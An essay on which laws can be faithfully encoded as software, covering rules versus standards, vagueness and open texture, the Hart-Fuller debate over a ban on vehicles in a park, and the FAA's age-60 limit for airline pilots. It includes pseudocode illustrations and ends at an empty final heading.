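# Rules, Standards and Open Texture: Which Laws Can Be Written as Code

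## Rules, standards, open texture and encoding

Legal norms are the requirements, prohibitions, permissions and powers that make up the law. Some look easy to write as code. Applying a speed limit of 70 miles an hour means comparing two numbers, and tax and social security offices already use software to work out what people owe or can claim. A duty to take reasonable care contains no number, and sensible people can disagree about whether a driver met it. Most statutory norms fall somewhere between these two examples. The question for each is whether a programmer could write it as code without changing what it requires.

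### When a norm gets its content

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is set. Lawmakers fix the content of a rule before people act, while a judge, jury or official works out the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, so drivers know in advance what counts as a breach, and a court has little to decide except how fast the car was going. A requirement to drive at "a reasonable speed" is a standard. Drivers have to predict what a court will think, and the court has to decide what speed was reasonable on that road, in that weather and at that hour, as well as how fast the car was going. A rule that depends on a single measurable quantity, as the 70 limit does, is a bright-line threshold.

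The difference is one of degree, and the wording of a law does not always reveal it. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, compared a list of substances that nobody may release into the water supply with a bare ban on releasing "hazardous substances". The list is a rule and the ban is a standard. But if everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the ban works almost exactly like the list. Kaplow also kept timing apart from detail. A tax code is a set of rules and can be extremely intricate, while a jury in a small negligence case may apply an open-ended standard after looking at only a handful of circumstances. (How much detail is worth paying for is an economic question, which the retirement age for airline pilots will raise.)

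Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, described the mixed forms between a pure rule and a pure standard. A rule with exceptions is still a rule if lawmakers fix the exceptions in advance. For example, "70 miles an hour, except for ambulances on an emergency call" is clear to every driver. The rule starts to move toward a standard when judges add exceptions as they go. Korobkin imagined courts that occasionally excuse a driver who sped to avoid hitting another car or to get a sick friend to hospital. The more often courts do so, the less drivers can tell from the posted limit what the law allows.

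A list of unweighted factors is closer to a standard than to a rule. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, a court named six factors that bear on whether a contract may free a service provider from liability for its own negligence. The answer is easy if none of the six is present, but the list does not settle cases where only some are, because the court gave the factors no weights.

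A standard can also carry a presumption. A law might require a reasonable speed and add that anything above 70 counts as unreasonable unless the driver proves otherwise. Exceeding 70 then shifts the burden of proof to the driver but doesn't decide the case. Precedent can go further and turn part of a standard into a rule. In Korobkin's example, landlords must provide "habitable" apartments, and a court holds that an apartment without heat is not habitable. If later courts treat that decision as settling the point for every unheated apartment, it becomes a rule within the standard, while the effect of leaking roofs and insects on habitability remains open to argument.

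### From text to program

An encoding is a version of a legal norm that a computer can execute. For the speed limit it takes four lines:

```
IF    the road is a motorway
AND   the car's speed is greater than 70 miles an hour
THEN  the driver has broken the speed limit
ELSE  the driver has not broken the speed limit
```

Given a type of road and a number, the program always reaches an answer. Now change one condition:

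```
IF    the road is a motorway
AND   the car's speed is greater than is reasonable
THEN  the driver has broken the speed limit
ELSE  the driver has not broken the speed limit
```

The first line runs as before. At the second line, the program has a speed but nothing to compare it with, because "reasonable" is an undefined condition, a word the law uses without defining. The programmer can write in a number, perhaps 60, so that the program runs to the end. Alternatively, the program can stop, prompt a person to decide whether the speed is reasonable, and continue from the answer.

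The Computer-Readable Legislation Project, run by the office that drafts Jersey's legislation, treats an evaluative word as another point at which the program needs human input. Its example is a person who used force. If the jury accept that the force was reasonable, they will acquit, and otherwise they will convict. A program can represent that structure without being able to determine what reasonable force is. Soni and Adithya (2025), in *On Rules as Code, Legislative Drafting, and Discretion*, interviewed the project's leader, Matthew Waddington, who described building such structures in an ordinary spreadsheet. Each condition can take the value "yes", "no" or "unanswered". Without the third value, the program would have to treat an open question as settled.

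A faithful encoding gives the same answer as the law where the law determines one, and adds no answer of its own where the law leaves the question to someone's judgement.

An encoding can fail the first half of this test because of a programmer's slip. If the law forbids driving faster than 70 and the programmer types "70 or more", the program gives the wrong answer only for drivers doing exactly 70. An encoding can also fail when the programmer copies one statute perfectly but the law's answer depends on something outside it. The Jersey project points out that a statute may create an offence without mentioning that young children cannot commit it, or that duress is a defence. A program built from that statute alone would wrongly treat a young child as guilty.

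Replacing "reasonable" with 60 fails the second half. The resulting program looks more complete than the one that stops because it gives an answer for every driver, but the programmer chose those answers. Even if a court would agree with most of them, the encoding is unfaithful because the law gave that decision to the court. Waddington objected to coders replacing the text with an approximation and relying on a judge to correct it later. He told Soni and Adithya that if a government wants automatic results that a judge can overrule, the drafter should write that arrangement openly into the legislation.

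Programmers can make law without meaning to. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) examined a regulation on tachographs, the devices that record how long lorry drivers spend at the wheel. Computers enforce the regulation automatically, but its text is often unclear, so the programmers ended up deciding what was legal. This can happen even with a numerical speed limit. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog described an experiment in which 52 programmers independently automated the enforcement of speed limits. Each wrote a program that took a car's recorded speeds from an hour-long commute, counted the violations and issued mock tickets. Because the sensor took readings continuously, the programmers had to decide whether a long run of speeding readings was one offence or hundreds. According to the Centre, enforcement by hand had never required that choice. Comparing a speed with the limit is easy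 to encode faithfully, but the number of tickets depended on what each programmer thought sensible.

### Four obstacles

At least four separate problems can prevent a law from being encoded faithfully, and a solution to one can be useless or harmful when applied to another. Writers on law and computing often group them all under "vagueness" or "open texture".

A term is vague if it has no sharp boundary in current usage. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, gave the example of a rule that drivers must have their lights on after dark. Midnight is dark and noon is not, but dusk is unclear, and the drafter knows this when writing the rule. Waddington (2025), in *Issues with the use and coding of “may” in Commonwealth legislation*, placed words on a spectrum of vagueness, with mathematical expressions at one end, "reasonable" at the other and most of the language in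 between. A program can handle midnight and noon, but for dusk it needs a cut-off that the law does not contain. The legislature can provide one, such as half an hour after sunset, and the new rule can then be encoded exactly. But it is a different norm, and some drivers who arguably complied with the old rule will break the new one. Coders who choose the boundaries themselves tend to choose differently. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites work by Witt and colleagues in which legally trained coders of the Australian Copyright Act diverged unless they first agreed on its key terms.

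Open texture is the possibility that an unforeseen case will leave the application of a term undecided, even if the term seems precise today. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea, and Schauer illustrated it with J. L. Austin's exploding goldfinch. If zoologists agreed on a complete definition of a goldfinch, and a creature that met every part of it then blew up in front of them, it would be unclear whether the creature was a goldfinch. The definition had no known borderline cases, and more careful drafting would not have helped, because nobody foresaw this one. It would also be unclear whether a statute protecting goldfinches applied to the creature. A program encoding that statute would check the listed features, find them all present and report a protected bird, with no sign of the uncertainty. A programmer can at least mark where a program should stop for a vague term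 like "dusk", but cannot do so for a case nobody has foreseen.

A purpose exception arises when a rule's words are clear but following them would defeat its purpose. Schauer's examples include *United States v. Kirby* (1868), in which an officer had arrested a mail carrier. A federal statute made it an offence to wilfully obstruct the mail or its carriers, but the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover the arrest. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel von Pufendorf discussed a surgeon who performs an emergency operation in the street, in a town that forbids drawing blood there. The officer and the surgeon both clearly did what the words forbid, so a literal encoding of the rules would find them guilty.

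Whether that makes the encoding unfaithful depends on the legal system. Where judges may make such exceptions, the program has given the wrong answer. But Schauer argued, against a view he attributed to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, that law need not work this way. A legal system can accept an occasional bad result in order to stop judges, bureaucrats and police officers from rewriting rules whenever they think they know better. In that system the literal program is right. So the same code could be a faithful encoding in one country and an unfaithful one in another with an identically worded statute. Programmers can add an exception once a court has made it ("unless the person is an officer making an arrest"), but they cannot list in advance all the exceptions that courts will make.

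Lawmakers also leave some judgements to other people on purpose. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains that legislators use words such as "reasonable", "fair" and "unconscionable" to give courts discretion to decide case by case. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise observes that "reasonable", "good faith" and "material" resist formalization by design, but it calls this open texture. That label invites confusion, and Schauer complained about law professors who use it loosely, for which he partly blamed Hart. Open texture concerns cases nobody foresaw, such as an exploding goldfinch, whereas lawmakers intend courts to decide what is reasonable. A sharper definition would fix the vagueness of "dusk", but here it would remove the discretion that lawmakers meant to give.

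As a drafter, Waddington wants to settle whose opinion determines what is "reasonable". It might be a court's, or that of a technical expert assessing what weight a wall can bear. Once the text makes that clear, a program can request the opinion from the right source. A program may need a person's decision even when the wording is not vague. "The inspector may grant an exemption" is plain English, but rewording it would not let a program determine whether the inspector will grant one.

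No sharp line separates delegated judgement from ordinary vagueness. Even a duty to drive at a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed seems to have clear cases, since driving at 150 miles an hour past a school at closing time would plainly breach it. Schauer counted this duty among his examples when he suggested that some legal language is so vague that, taken by itself, it has no clear cases at all, which seems too strong. Still, the law can leave even an easy question to a court, and very little is lost if a program refers it there.

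### Finding the facts

All four obstacles concern what a norm requires once the facts are known. Finding out the facts is a different problem, and it affects the simplest rules as much as the loosest standards. If a faulty radar gun reports 74 for a car that was doing 68, the four-line program will wrongly return a breach, even though it encodes the law correctly.

In the interview with Soni and Adithya, Waddington imagined a law that anyone with a dog in the house must display a notice readable from the street. The logic is trivial (if there is a dog, there must be a notice), but someone has to establish that the dog exists, that it lives at this address and that a passer-by could read the notice. He listed these questions alongside harder ones, such as whether a stuffed dog counts, or a dog that spends alternate weeks with each half of a divorced couple. The first group are questions of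 fact, while the harder ones are about what the law's terms cover. If everyone involved had watched a complete and accurate film of the household for a year, they would know where the dog slept every night, but they might still disagree about whether a dog that comes and goes every other week is "in the house" for the purposes of the law.

A legislature can make the facts easier for a computer to find by defining them in terms of data the computer can read. It could provide that a house has a dog whenever a computerised licence register lists one there, and that a notice is readable whenever software can read it in a street-mapping photograph. The whole law would then run without human input. Waddington thought no one would enact such a law because it would also punish an owner if a pedestrian hid the notice as the camera car drove past.

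## The ban on vehicles in the park: Hart against Fuller

Legal philosophers have mostly argued about questions like the stuffed dog through one invented rule, a ban on vehicles in a public park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, used the ban to show that legal rules have plain cases as well as doubtful ones. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing what it is for. If Hart was right, a programmer can take the plain cases from the rule's words and mark the rest for a person to decide, but on Fuller's view even the plain cases depend on the rule's purpose, which the text may not state.

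### Waismann on gold and cats

Hart borrowed the phrase "open texture" from Friedrich Waismann, a Vienna Circle philosopher who had moved to Oxford. Waismann used it in 1945 in an argument about verification, not law. Many philosophers then held that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. Waismann objected that nobody can completely verify most statements about physical things, because nobody can completely define the words in them.

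Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, explains that a complete definition of "gold" would have to cover every situation in which someone might need to decide whether a thing is gold. A chemist can keep adding tests, but only for features somebody has already thought of. Waismann imagined a cat that suddenly grew to an enormous size. People use the word "cat" every day without difficulty, though they have never had a reason to decide whether such a creature would still be a cat.

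Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness, which more accurate rules for using a word can cure. He described open texture as something like the "possibility of vagueness". A definition of gold stays open to correction however many tests it contains, but Waismann called the texture of logical and mathematical concepts closed. The definition of an even number is complete, and no discovery about the physical world could cast doubt on whether 8 is even.

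Every condition that a program evaluates by itself has to be closed in this sense. In the speed limit program, the comparison of two numbers is already closed, but "car" and "motorway" are open. To run it without human help, the programmer has to replace each of those words with a list or a test, and the replacement will behave differently from the word as soon as an unexpected case turns up.

Some philosophers think Waismann described open texture badly. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that he treated vagueness as a fluctuating use of a word, wrongly equated open texture with the possibility of vagueness, and seemed to assume that only definitions can draw boundaries. These objections concern his classification, so a programmer would still be unprepared for a nine-foot cat whichever account is right.

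### Hart's core and penumbra

Hart's rule forbids taking a vehicle into the park. It plainly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the settled cases the core of the rule and the debatable ones its penumbra. He thought every rule must have a core, because people could not use general words to tell each other what to do unless those words clearly applied to some things.

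In the penumbra, somebody has to decide whether something like a toy car counts as a vehicle under park law, because deduction cannot settle the question. Logic establishes that the ban applies to an aeroplane if an aeroplane is a vehicle, but not whether it is one. Hart saw this act of classification as central to a judge's work. A computer can carry out the deduction perfectly, but only after someone has classified the aeroplane.

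Hart was arguing with the legal realists, a group of American writers who had attacked the idea that judges merely deduce their decisions from rules. He thought they had opened people's eyes to what courts do, and he agreed with them about the penumbra. But he objected to their treating all law as penumbra, because there cannot be borderline cases without a border. Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, had written in 1930 that rules matter only as aids to predicting what judges will do, and are otherwise "pretty playthings", though he withdrew the remark in the next edition of the same book.

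Some critics wanted to count the social aims that guide judges in doubtful cases as part of the law. Hart preferred to say that laws are incomplete and that judges have to complete them sensibly. He feared that counting those aims as law would make every legal question look penumbral, so that whether the ban covers cars would seem as open to argument as whether it covers roller skates.

Hart was not entirely fair to his opponents. Schauer points out that Llewellyn himself had warned that the disputes worth taking to court are an abnormal sample, about as typical of ordinary disputes as a rare disease is of everyday life. Sebok (1999), in *Finding Wittgenstein at the Core of the Rule of Recognition*, doubts that the realists thought social aims were hidden in legal rules for judges to draw out. The major realists doubted that law could bind judges at all. Fuller did find purposes within the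 law, and Sebok concludes that this part of Hart's lecture was really aimed at him.

The quarrel with the realists still matters for encoding, because if law were only a prediction of judges' behaviour, a program could only forecast their decisions. Hart returned to the point in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), with an example from sport. A scorer may have the final word on the score and may sometimes get it wrong, but still has a duty to apply the scoring rule. Hart contrasted this with an imaginary game called "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer announces. A computer could keep the score in the ordinary game, even if the scorer could overrule it, but in scorer's discretion it could only guess what the scorer would announce.

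### Why a longer list would not help

Hart gave two reasons in 1961 why drafters cannot eliminate the penumbra by adding detail, and only one of them concerns a lack of information.

That one is ignorance of fact. Human lawmakers do not know what combinations of features the future will bring. If the world had a limited number of features, and lawmakers knew all of them and every way they could combine, they could decide each possible case in advance. Judges would never have to make a fresh choice, and a complete program would be possible.

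The other reason is indeterminacy of aim. Lawmakers who ban vehicles have decided that peace in the park is worth excluding cars, buses and motorcycles. They have not decided whether it is also worth disappointing children who want to drive electric toy cars there, because they never compared the two. When a child arrives with such a car, somebody has to choose between peace in the park and the child's enjoyment, and that choice makes the original aim more definite.

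Better research, such as testing a draft against thousands of imagined cases, could reduce lawmakers' ignorance, but it could not uncover an aim they never formed. If a programmer asked the council what it had intended for toy cars, the answer would be a new decision, even if the council called it an explanation of the old one.

Judges can avoid such choices by fixing the meaning of a word. They pick out some features of the plain cases and insist that anything with those features falls under the rule, whatever the consequences. Hart accepted that this makes the law more predictable, but objected that it settles future questions "in the dark", before anyone knows what they involve. *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* notes that he considered open texture an advantage because it leaves room to interpret a rule reasonably when an unforeseen problem arises.

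Hart thought the difficulty was more serious in some areas of law than in others. Fixed rules work well where very few circumstances would change anyone's view of an act. Killing is his clearest example, because the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly easy to state. Fixed rules also work well where the choice of rule is arbitrary but everyone needs to follow the same one, as with the side of the road to drive on or the formalities for transferring land. These areas are promising subjects for code, for much the same reasons.

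Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart's open texture is not Waismann's idea and is closer to what lawyers ordinarily call vagueness. Thornton blames the translation. Waismann's German phrase, *Porosität der Begriffe*, means the porosity of concepts. The English version left out the word "concepts", which made it easy to apply the phrase to law itself. Hart's examples support Thornton, since anyone drafting the park rule in 1958 could have predicted an argument about bicycles. The indeterminacy of aim is even further from Waismann's idea, because it can arise when every word in the rule is clear, as in Fuller's best-known example.

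### The truck and the two sleepers

Fuller supposed that some local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other residents think it would be an eyesore and invoke the ban on vehicles. If "vehicle" has a standard meaning that it carries into every rule, the truck should belong to Hart's core rather than to the penumbra. Yet few people would think the ban was meant to keep out monuments.

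Fuller also offered a different explanation of why the ordinary car is an easy case. He thought people recognise that the ban covers it because they can see roughly what the ban is for. The council may have wanted quiet or to protect people out for a stroll, but a noisy car would defeat either aim. Nobody needs to work out the exact purpose, because every plausible one would rule out the car.

Fuller's other main example is a law that sets a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police bring two men before a judge. One is a passenger who was sitting upright at three in the morning, gently snoring while he waited for a late train. The other had brought a blanket and a pillow and settled down for the night, but an officer arrested him before he fell asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and released the first would have been unfaithful to the law. He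 plainly thought not, since the law was evidently aimed at people who bed down in the station.

Fuller also offered an unfinished sentence, which required all improvements to be promptly reported but left out to whom. "Improvements" suggests recovering patients if the report goes to the head nurse, and building work if it goes to the town planning authority. He concluded that readers work out what a rule requires partly by asking what problem it could be meant to solve.

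Throughout his reply, Fuller challenges Hart's core by claiming that words have no settled meaning until a purpose supplies one, but his own truck example counts against this claim. As Schauer observes, the example is striking only because the truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought the ban relevant. Schauer adds that an American lawyer who knows nothing about corporate insolvency can still understand much of a New Zealand statute on the subject at first reading. That would be hard to explain if words got all their meaning from the occasion of their use. Fuller's unfinished sentence shows only that some words need a lot of context. Hart also did not have to claim that single words have meaning in isolation, because whole sentences can have plain applications too.

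The truck may not be Fuller's best example. Someone could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, so the rule's wording doesn't conflict with its purpose. Schauer finds this unconvincing for a truck in working order, since people describe even vehicles that don't run as "disabled vehicles". He still prefers the station example, because sleep is a physical state and the passenger was asleep.

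Fuller's other claim, that the clear meaning of a law's words may not settle what the law requires, is harder to dismiss. The passenger was certainly asleep, so his case falls within the core meaning of "sleep", but it is still reasonable to ask whether a court should fine him. Hart's 1958 lecture gave little attention to this possibility because all his difficult cases involved doubt about the word itself.

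But Fuller overreached in claiming that purpose decides every case rather than only some. Someone who drives a silent electric car through the park at walking pace disturbs and endangers nobody, so neither of the purposes Fuller mentioned is a reason to exclude the car. If purpose decided every case, this driver would have a serious argument, and so would every other driver who could give a reason why their trip was harmless. Yet most people would say that the car is banned. Schauer makes a related point with the driver of a pickup truck who arrives with a family and a picnic, reads the sign and turns round. The driver can tell from the wording that the truck is banned, without considering the council's aims.

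A judge who fines the man with the blanket punishes someone the words of the rule don't cover, which is a problem the memorial doesn't raise. Releasing the snoring passenger means making an exception for someone they do cover. Hart noted that courts may keep to the ordinary meaning of a criminal statute because they think it fairer to the accused, and that this is itself a social policy. A judge who cares about purpose could reasonably release both men.

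### Who was right?

Schauer thinks Hart had the sounder philosophy of language and was right that a rule's words can produce clear cases. He calls Fuller's ventures into philosophy clumsier, but thinks Fuller noticed something important about how American judges behave. Schauer separates failures of language, such as not knowing what to call the exploding goldfinch, from cases like the memorial or the sleeping passenger, where the words clearly apply but the law gives a bad result.

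American courts have not dealt with the second kind of failure consistently. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a young man had killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. The majority and the dissent agreed that New York's statute on wills, read literally, gave it to him, but the majority refused to let him have it. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), by contrast, a statute set a filing deadline of "prior to December 31", and the Supreme Court enforced those words despite the argument that Congress had surely meant to include the last day of the year. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978), it applied the plain words of the Endangered Species Act to protect the habitat of a three-inch fish, at a cost of millions of dollars. Even the law of wills is less uniform than *Riggs* suggests. Schauer reports numerous decisions that let people inherit although they bore some responsibility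 for the death.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about facts. Fuller believed that most judges and lawyers in common law countries read rules in the light of their purposes, while Hart's tone suggests that he thought they relied more on the plain words. Experimenters have since asked ordinary people and language models about the park rule. By 1983 Hart had moved some way towards Fuller. He conceded that a legal system could use purpose or intention, instead of language, to separate the core of a rule from its penumbra, and such a system might well allow the memorial. Schauer reads this as a concession about what legal systems may do. Fuller had made the stronger claim that reading rules by their purposes is part of what makes something law.

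In *On the Open Texture of Law*, Schauer (2011) extended his argument that each legal system chooses whether to allow exceptions based on a rule's purpose. He accepted that language has an open texture and that law inherits it. He denied that law necessarily has an additional open texture of its own, or that legal rules are necessarily defeasible, meaning open to exceptions that nobody has written down. He saw both as features of certain rules in certain systems. He was arguing against Hart's 1961 view that the exceptions to a rule may be impossible to list completely and that a rule ending in "unless ..." is still a rule.

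The best reply on Hart's behalf is that a legal system can deny judges the power to choose without removing the need for a choice. Suppose that judges in some country may never add exceptions, and that they order the patriots to take their truck away. The council that banned vehicles still never weighed a quiet park against a war memorial, and applying the words does not show that it did. The system has merely decided in advance to follow the words in every unforeseen case. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* anticipates this by allowing that legal systems may either acknowledge or ignore the need for further choices. The need arises even though everyone knows what a truck is, because it comes from the limits of human foresight and not just from language, so no system escapes it.

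Hart could add that an instruction to follow the words is itself a general rule. He pointed out that canons of interpretation contain general terms, which need interpreting too. A judge who may depart from the text only when its meaning is not "plain" still has to decide what counts as plain. Schauer can easily answer that this is the same open texture of language, which he never denied, occurring in the rules for interpreting rules.

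The reply succeeds for open texture, if that means that lawmakers' aims are always partly unsettled, but it fails for defeasibility. Hart compared legal rules to a promise to visit a friend. People may rightly break the promise if keeping it would mean neglecting someone dangerously ill, yet promises still bind. Holton explains that any exception to a simple universal statement shows it to be false, so a rule that survives its exceptions must have a different form. This shows that rules can contain an unwritten "unless", but not that every rule must. A legislature can make a rule with no unwritten exceptions if the courts are willing to cooperate.

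### The park rule as a program

The simplest encoding keeps the rule's own word:

```
IF    a person takes a thing into the park
AND   the thing is a vehicle
THEN  the person has broken the rule
ELSE  the person has not broken the rule
```

"Vehicle" is an undefined condition here, so the program stops and prompts someone for an answer. It makes no mistakes about bicycles or aeroplanes, because a person decides those cases. But it is nearly useless at the gate, because the park keeper has to confirm that each passing car is a vehicle.

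In the memorial example, the program's result can depend on the wording of the prompt. If the screen reads "Is this truck a vehicle?", the keeper will press "yes" and the program will report a breach. Hart originally asked whether to call something a vehicle "for the purpose of the rule". If the prompt includes those words, the keeper has a reason to think about why the park has a ban, and may press "no".

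To make the program run without help, the programmer can replace the word with a list of types:

```
BANNED TYPES: car, van, bus, truck, motorcycle

IF    a person takes a thing into the park
AND   the thing's type is on the list
THEN  the person has broken the rule
ELSE  the person has not broken the rule
```

This version handles ordinary cars correctly and instantly. But it allows bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes only because the programmer left them out, and it would ban them if the programmer added them. Either way, the encoding is unfaithful to the law, because the programmer has answered a question that the law left to a court.

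A test based on features works no better. Hart imagined a judge who defines a vehicle as anything that normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. He noted that this definition would include an electric toy car but exclude bicycles and aeroplanes. Ogleznev mentions newer doubtful cases, including electric wheelchairs, Segways and hoverboards. The three-feature test would ban all of these, while the list of five types would allow them all. A programmer choosing between the two kinds of definition in 1958 would have unknowingly decided whether to ban hoverboards.

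The program works better if it can also refer a case to a person. The programmer can list the things that are plainly vehicles and the things that plainly are not, and have the program refer everything else. This puts Hart's core and penumbra into code, and it is about as faithful as code can be to doubtful words. Because of open texture, the lists can still fail in cases nobody foresaw, like that of the exploding goldfinch.

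Neither list helps with an ambulance, which is plainly a vehicle. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) includes ambulances, pushchairs and wheelchairs among the many variations that later writers have added to Hart's example. A programmer can deal with the ambulance by writing an exception:

```
BANNED TYPES: car, van, bus, truck, motorcycle

IF    a person takes a thing into the park
AND   the thing's type is on the list
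AND   NOT (the thing is an ambulance on an emergency call)
THEN  the person has broken the rule
ELSE  the person has not broken the rule
```

Here is how the three programs treat the main cases, counting an ambulance as a van:

| Case | The word "vehicle" alone | List of types | List with ambulance exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family car | Refers to a person | Banned | Banned |
| Bicycle, roller skates, toy car or aeroplane | Refers to a person | Allowed | Allowed |
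| Ambulance on an emergency call | Refers to a person | Banned | Allowed |
| Working truck as a war memorial | Refers to a person | Banned | Banned |

The exception in the third program covers only ambulances. The program still bans a private car taking a badly bleeding man to hospital, and it still bans Fuller's truck. The programmer could add an exception for each, but may not have the authority to. If the council or a court has made an exception for ambulances, the program states the law correctly. If the programmer added it out of common sense, in a country whose courts apply the literal wording, the program excuses ambulance drivers whom the law does not.

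The station rule cannot be repaired this way. A program that checks only whether someone was asleep would fine the snoring passenger and release the man with the blanket, the reverse of what Fuller suggested. An exception for people waiting for trains would free the passenger, but no exception could catch the other man, because exceptions only remove cases from a rule. To reach him, the programmer would have to redefine "sleep", for example as settling down for the night, and applying that definition would also require someone's judgement.

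An early artificial-intelligence program for the park ordinance could not distinguish Fuller's memorial truck from an ordinary vehicle. It was a rule-and-frame system, in which "frames" hold the attributes of various kinds of thing and if-then rules draw conclusions from them. It needed extensive definitions to produce even simple results. More sophisticated systems of this type avoid some of the problems. A programmer could, for example, add an attribute recording that a truck serves as a monument. But the programmer would have to think of monuments in advance, and the program would still need a rule about whether they are exempt. If no council or court has made that rule, the attribute only allows the program to flag the case as unresolved.

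If courts apply the rule as written, the two-list program is faithful when it reports a breach for the truck. If courts may make exceptions based on the rule's purpose, a faithful program must also check that there is no ground for an unwritten exception. This condition is undefined, and it applies to every case, including the family car. If the program stopped for it each time, it would be no more useful than the first version. It could instead report that the driver has broken the rule unless a court makes an exception, and leave anyone with an unusual case to seek one. That report is accurate for the truck but more cautious than necessary for the family car, where the law is not in doubt.

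Programmers have a harder task when courts sometimes follow a statute's words and sometimes its purpose, as American courts do. A program that followed the statute to the letter in *Locke*, accepting filings only before 31 December, would have reached the Supreme Court's answer. A program that was just as literal in *Riggs* would have given the property to whoever the will named, which was the wrong answer. The programmer could not have predicted from either statute's wording how the court would treat it, and would have had to study how judges had handled similar laws.

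## The retirement age for airline pilots: what precision costs

Legislatures could spare programmers some of this guesswork by drafting more precise laws, but precision costs money, and a precise law can still apply to the wrong people. In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, Colin Diver (1983) tried to work out how much precision is worth the expense. His main example was a 1959 US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule that barred anyone who had reached 60 from piloting an airliner.

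### One policy in three wordings

Diver imagined a regulator who wants pilots to retire when the risk of letting them continue outweighs the saving. The risk is the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do, and the saving is the cost of finding and training a replacement. The regulator could write this policy in at least three ways:

- **Age limit:** nobody may pilot a commercial aeroplane after their sixtieth birthday.
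- **Risk standard:** nobody may pilot a commercial aeroplane if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- **Medical table:** nobody may pilot a commercial aeroplane if they fall into a listed category. The tables set out every disqualifying combination of experience, hours flown, age, weight, blood pressure, heart rate, eyesight and so on.

Diver compared them on three criteria. A law is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone concerned accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

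| Wording | Transparency | Accessibility | Congruence with purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limit | High | High | Low, because age is a crude guide to risk |
| Risk standard | Low | Looks high, but the one question it asks may need many inquiries | Looks high, but depends on how officials read "unreasonable" |
| Medical table | High | Low | Possibly high, if the tables are accurate |

The risk standard gets two doubtful scores because Diver warned against judging a law by its wording alone. The standard is short and easy to remember, but a doctor who applied it conscientiously might have to check everything in the medical table. It matches the regulator's aim only if officials take "unreasonable" to mean that the risk costs more than it saves. Even its low score for transparency could change, because the standard would be as transparent as the age limit if every pilot understood "unreasonable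 risk" to mean "older than 60".

Diver suggested measuring the three qualities by giving a random sample of pilots imaginary cases to decide under each wording. The pilots' agreement with one another would measure transparency, their agreement with the regulator would measure congruence, and the time they took would measure accessibility. He thought such measures would be expensive and only approximate.

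He also doubted that a fourth wording could avoid the trade-offs. Suppose the regulator keeps the age limit but exempts especially robust pilots. An exemption for the "reasonably healthy" is vague, while one for anyone who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. An accurate exemption would need the medical tables again. Listing factors in the risk standard also helps little unless the regulator weights them, which the court in *Tunkl* did not do.

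### Fit pilots grounded, unfit pilots flying

The age limit is over-inclusive because it grounds healthy 61-year-olds who could have flown safely for years. It is also under-inclusive because it does not ground a 58-year-old whose judgement is failing.

The second fault is easier to repair, because a regulator can add another rule to catch unfit pilots whom the age limit misses. The current federal regulation, eCFR's *§ 121.383 Airman*, also requires airline pilots to hold any required medical certificate. But another restriction can't help a healthy 61-year-old, who needs an exemption. Several pilots applied for one, and Diver reports that the FAA refused every petition without a hearing.

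Officials applying a standard also misjudge individual cases. As Diver put it, greater transparency may replace errors in applying the law with errors in specifying it. Suppose that 100 pilots turn 60, and that 10 of them are dangerous. The age limit grounds all 100, including 90 who are safe. A medical board that correctly judges 90% of the safe pilots and 90% of the dangerous ones would ground nine safe pilots and let one dangerous pilot keep flying. The age limit therefore grounds one more dangerous pilot than the board would, along with 81 more safe ones. Diver cited an estimate by the pilots' union that training a new pilot cost $250,000. Replacing the 81 safe pilots would then cost about $20 million, so the age limit would be worth having only if one dangerous pilot were likely to do more harm than that, or if the board were very expensive to run.

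The FAA had no such figures in 1959. It admitted that the data did not identify an age at which flying became hazardous, and it chose 60 for lack of a better option. Replacing older pilots also seemed cheap at the time. Airlines were introducing jets, so even experienced pilots needed extensive training, and the FAA expected only 80 airline pilots to reach 60 by 1962.

By the early 1980s, between 500 and 1,000 pilots were reaching 60 each year, and no comparable change of aircraft was making their experience obsolete. Congress ordered a study, and in 1981 a National Institute on Aging panel found no convincing medical evidence for setting the limit at 60 or any other specific age. The panel still recommended keeping the limit because no available test predicted loss of function accurately enough to replace it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal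 agencies on procedure, called the rule a model of precise policy but acknowledged that it grounded many pilots who might still be fit.

Diver thought the number of wrongly grounded pilots and the number of lives at risk had both grown, and that nobody could say which mattered more. Given that uncertainty, he concluded that even a modest saving on hearings justified keeping the age limit. That seems a weak reason to end hundreds of careers a year. Uncertainty about which of two large harms is greater does not show that they are roughly equal, and if they are not, the cost of hearings hardly matters.

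### The limit in late 2026

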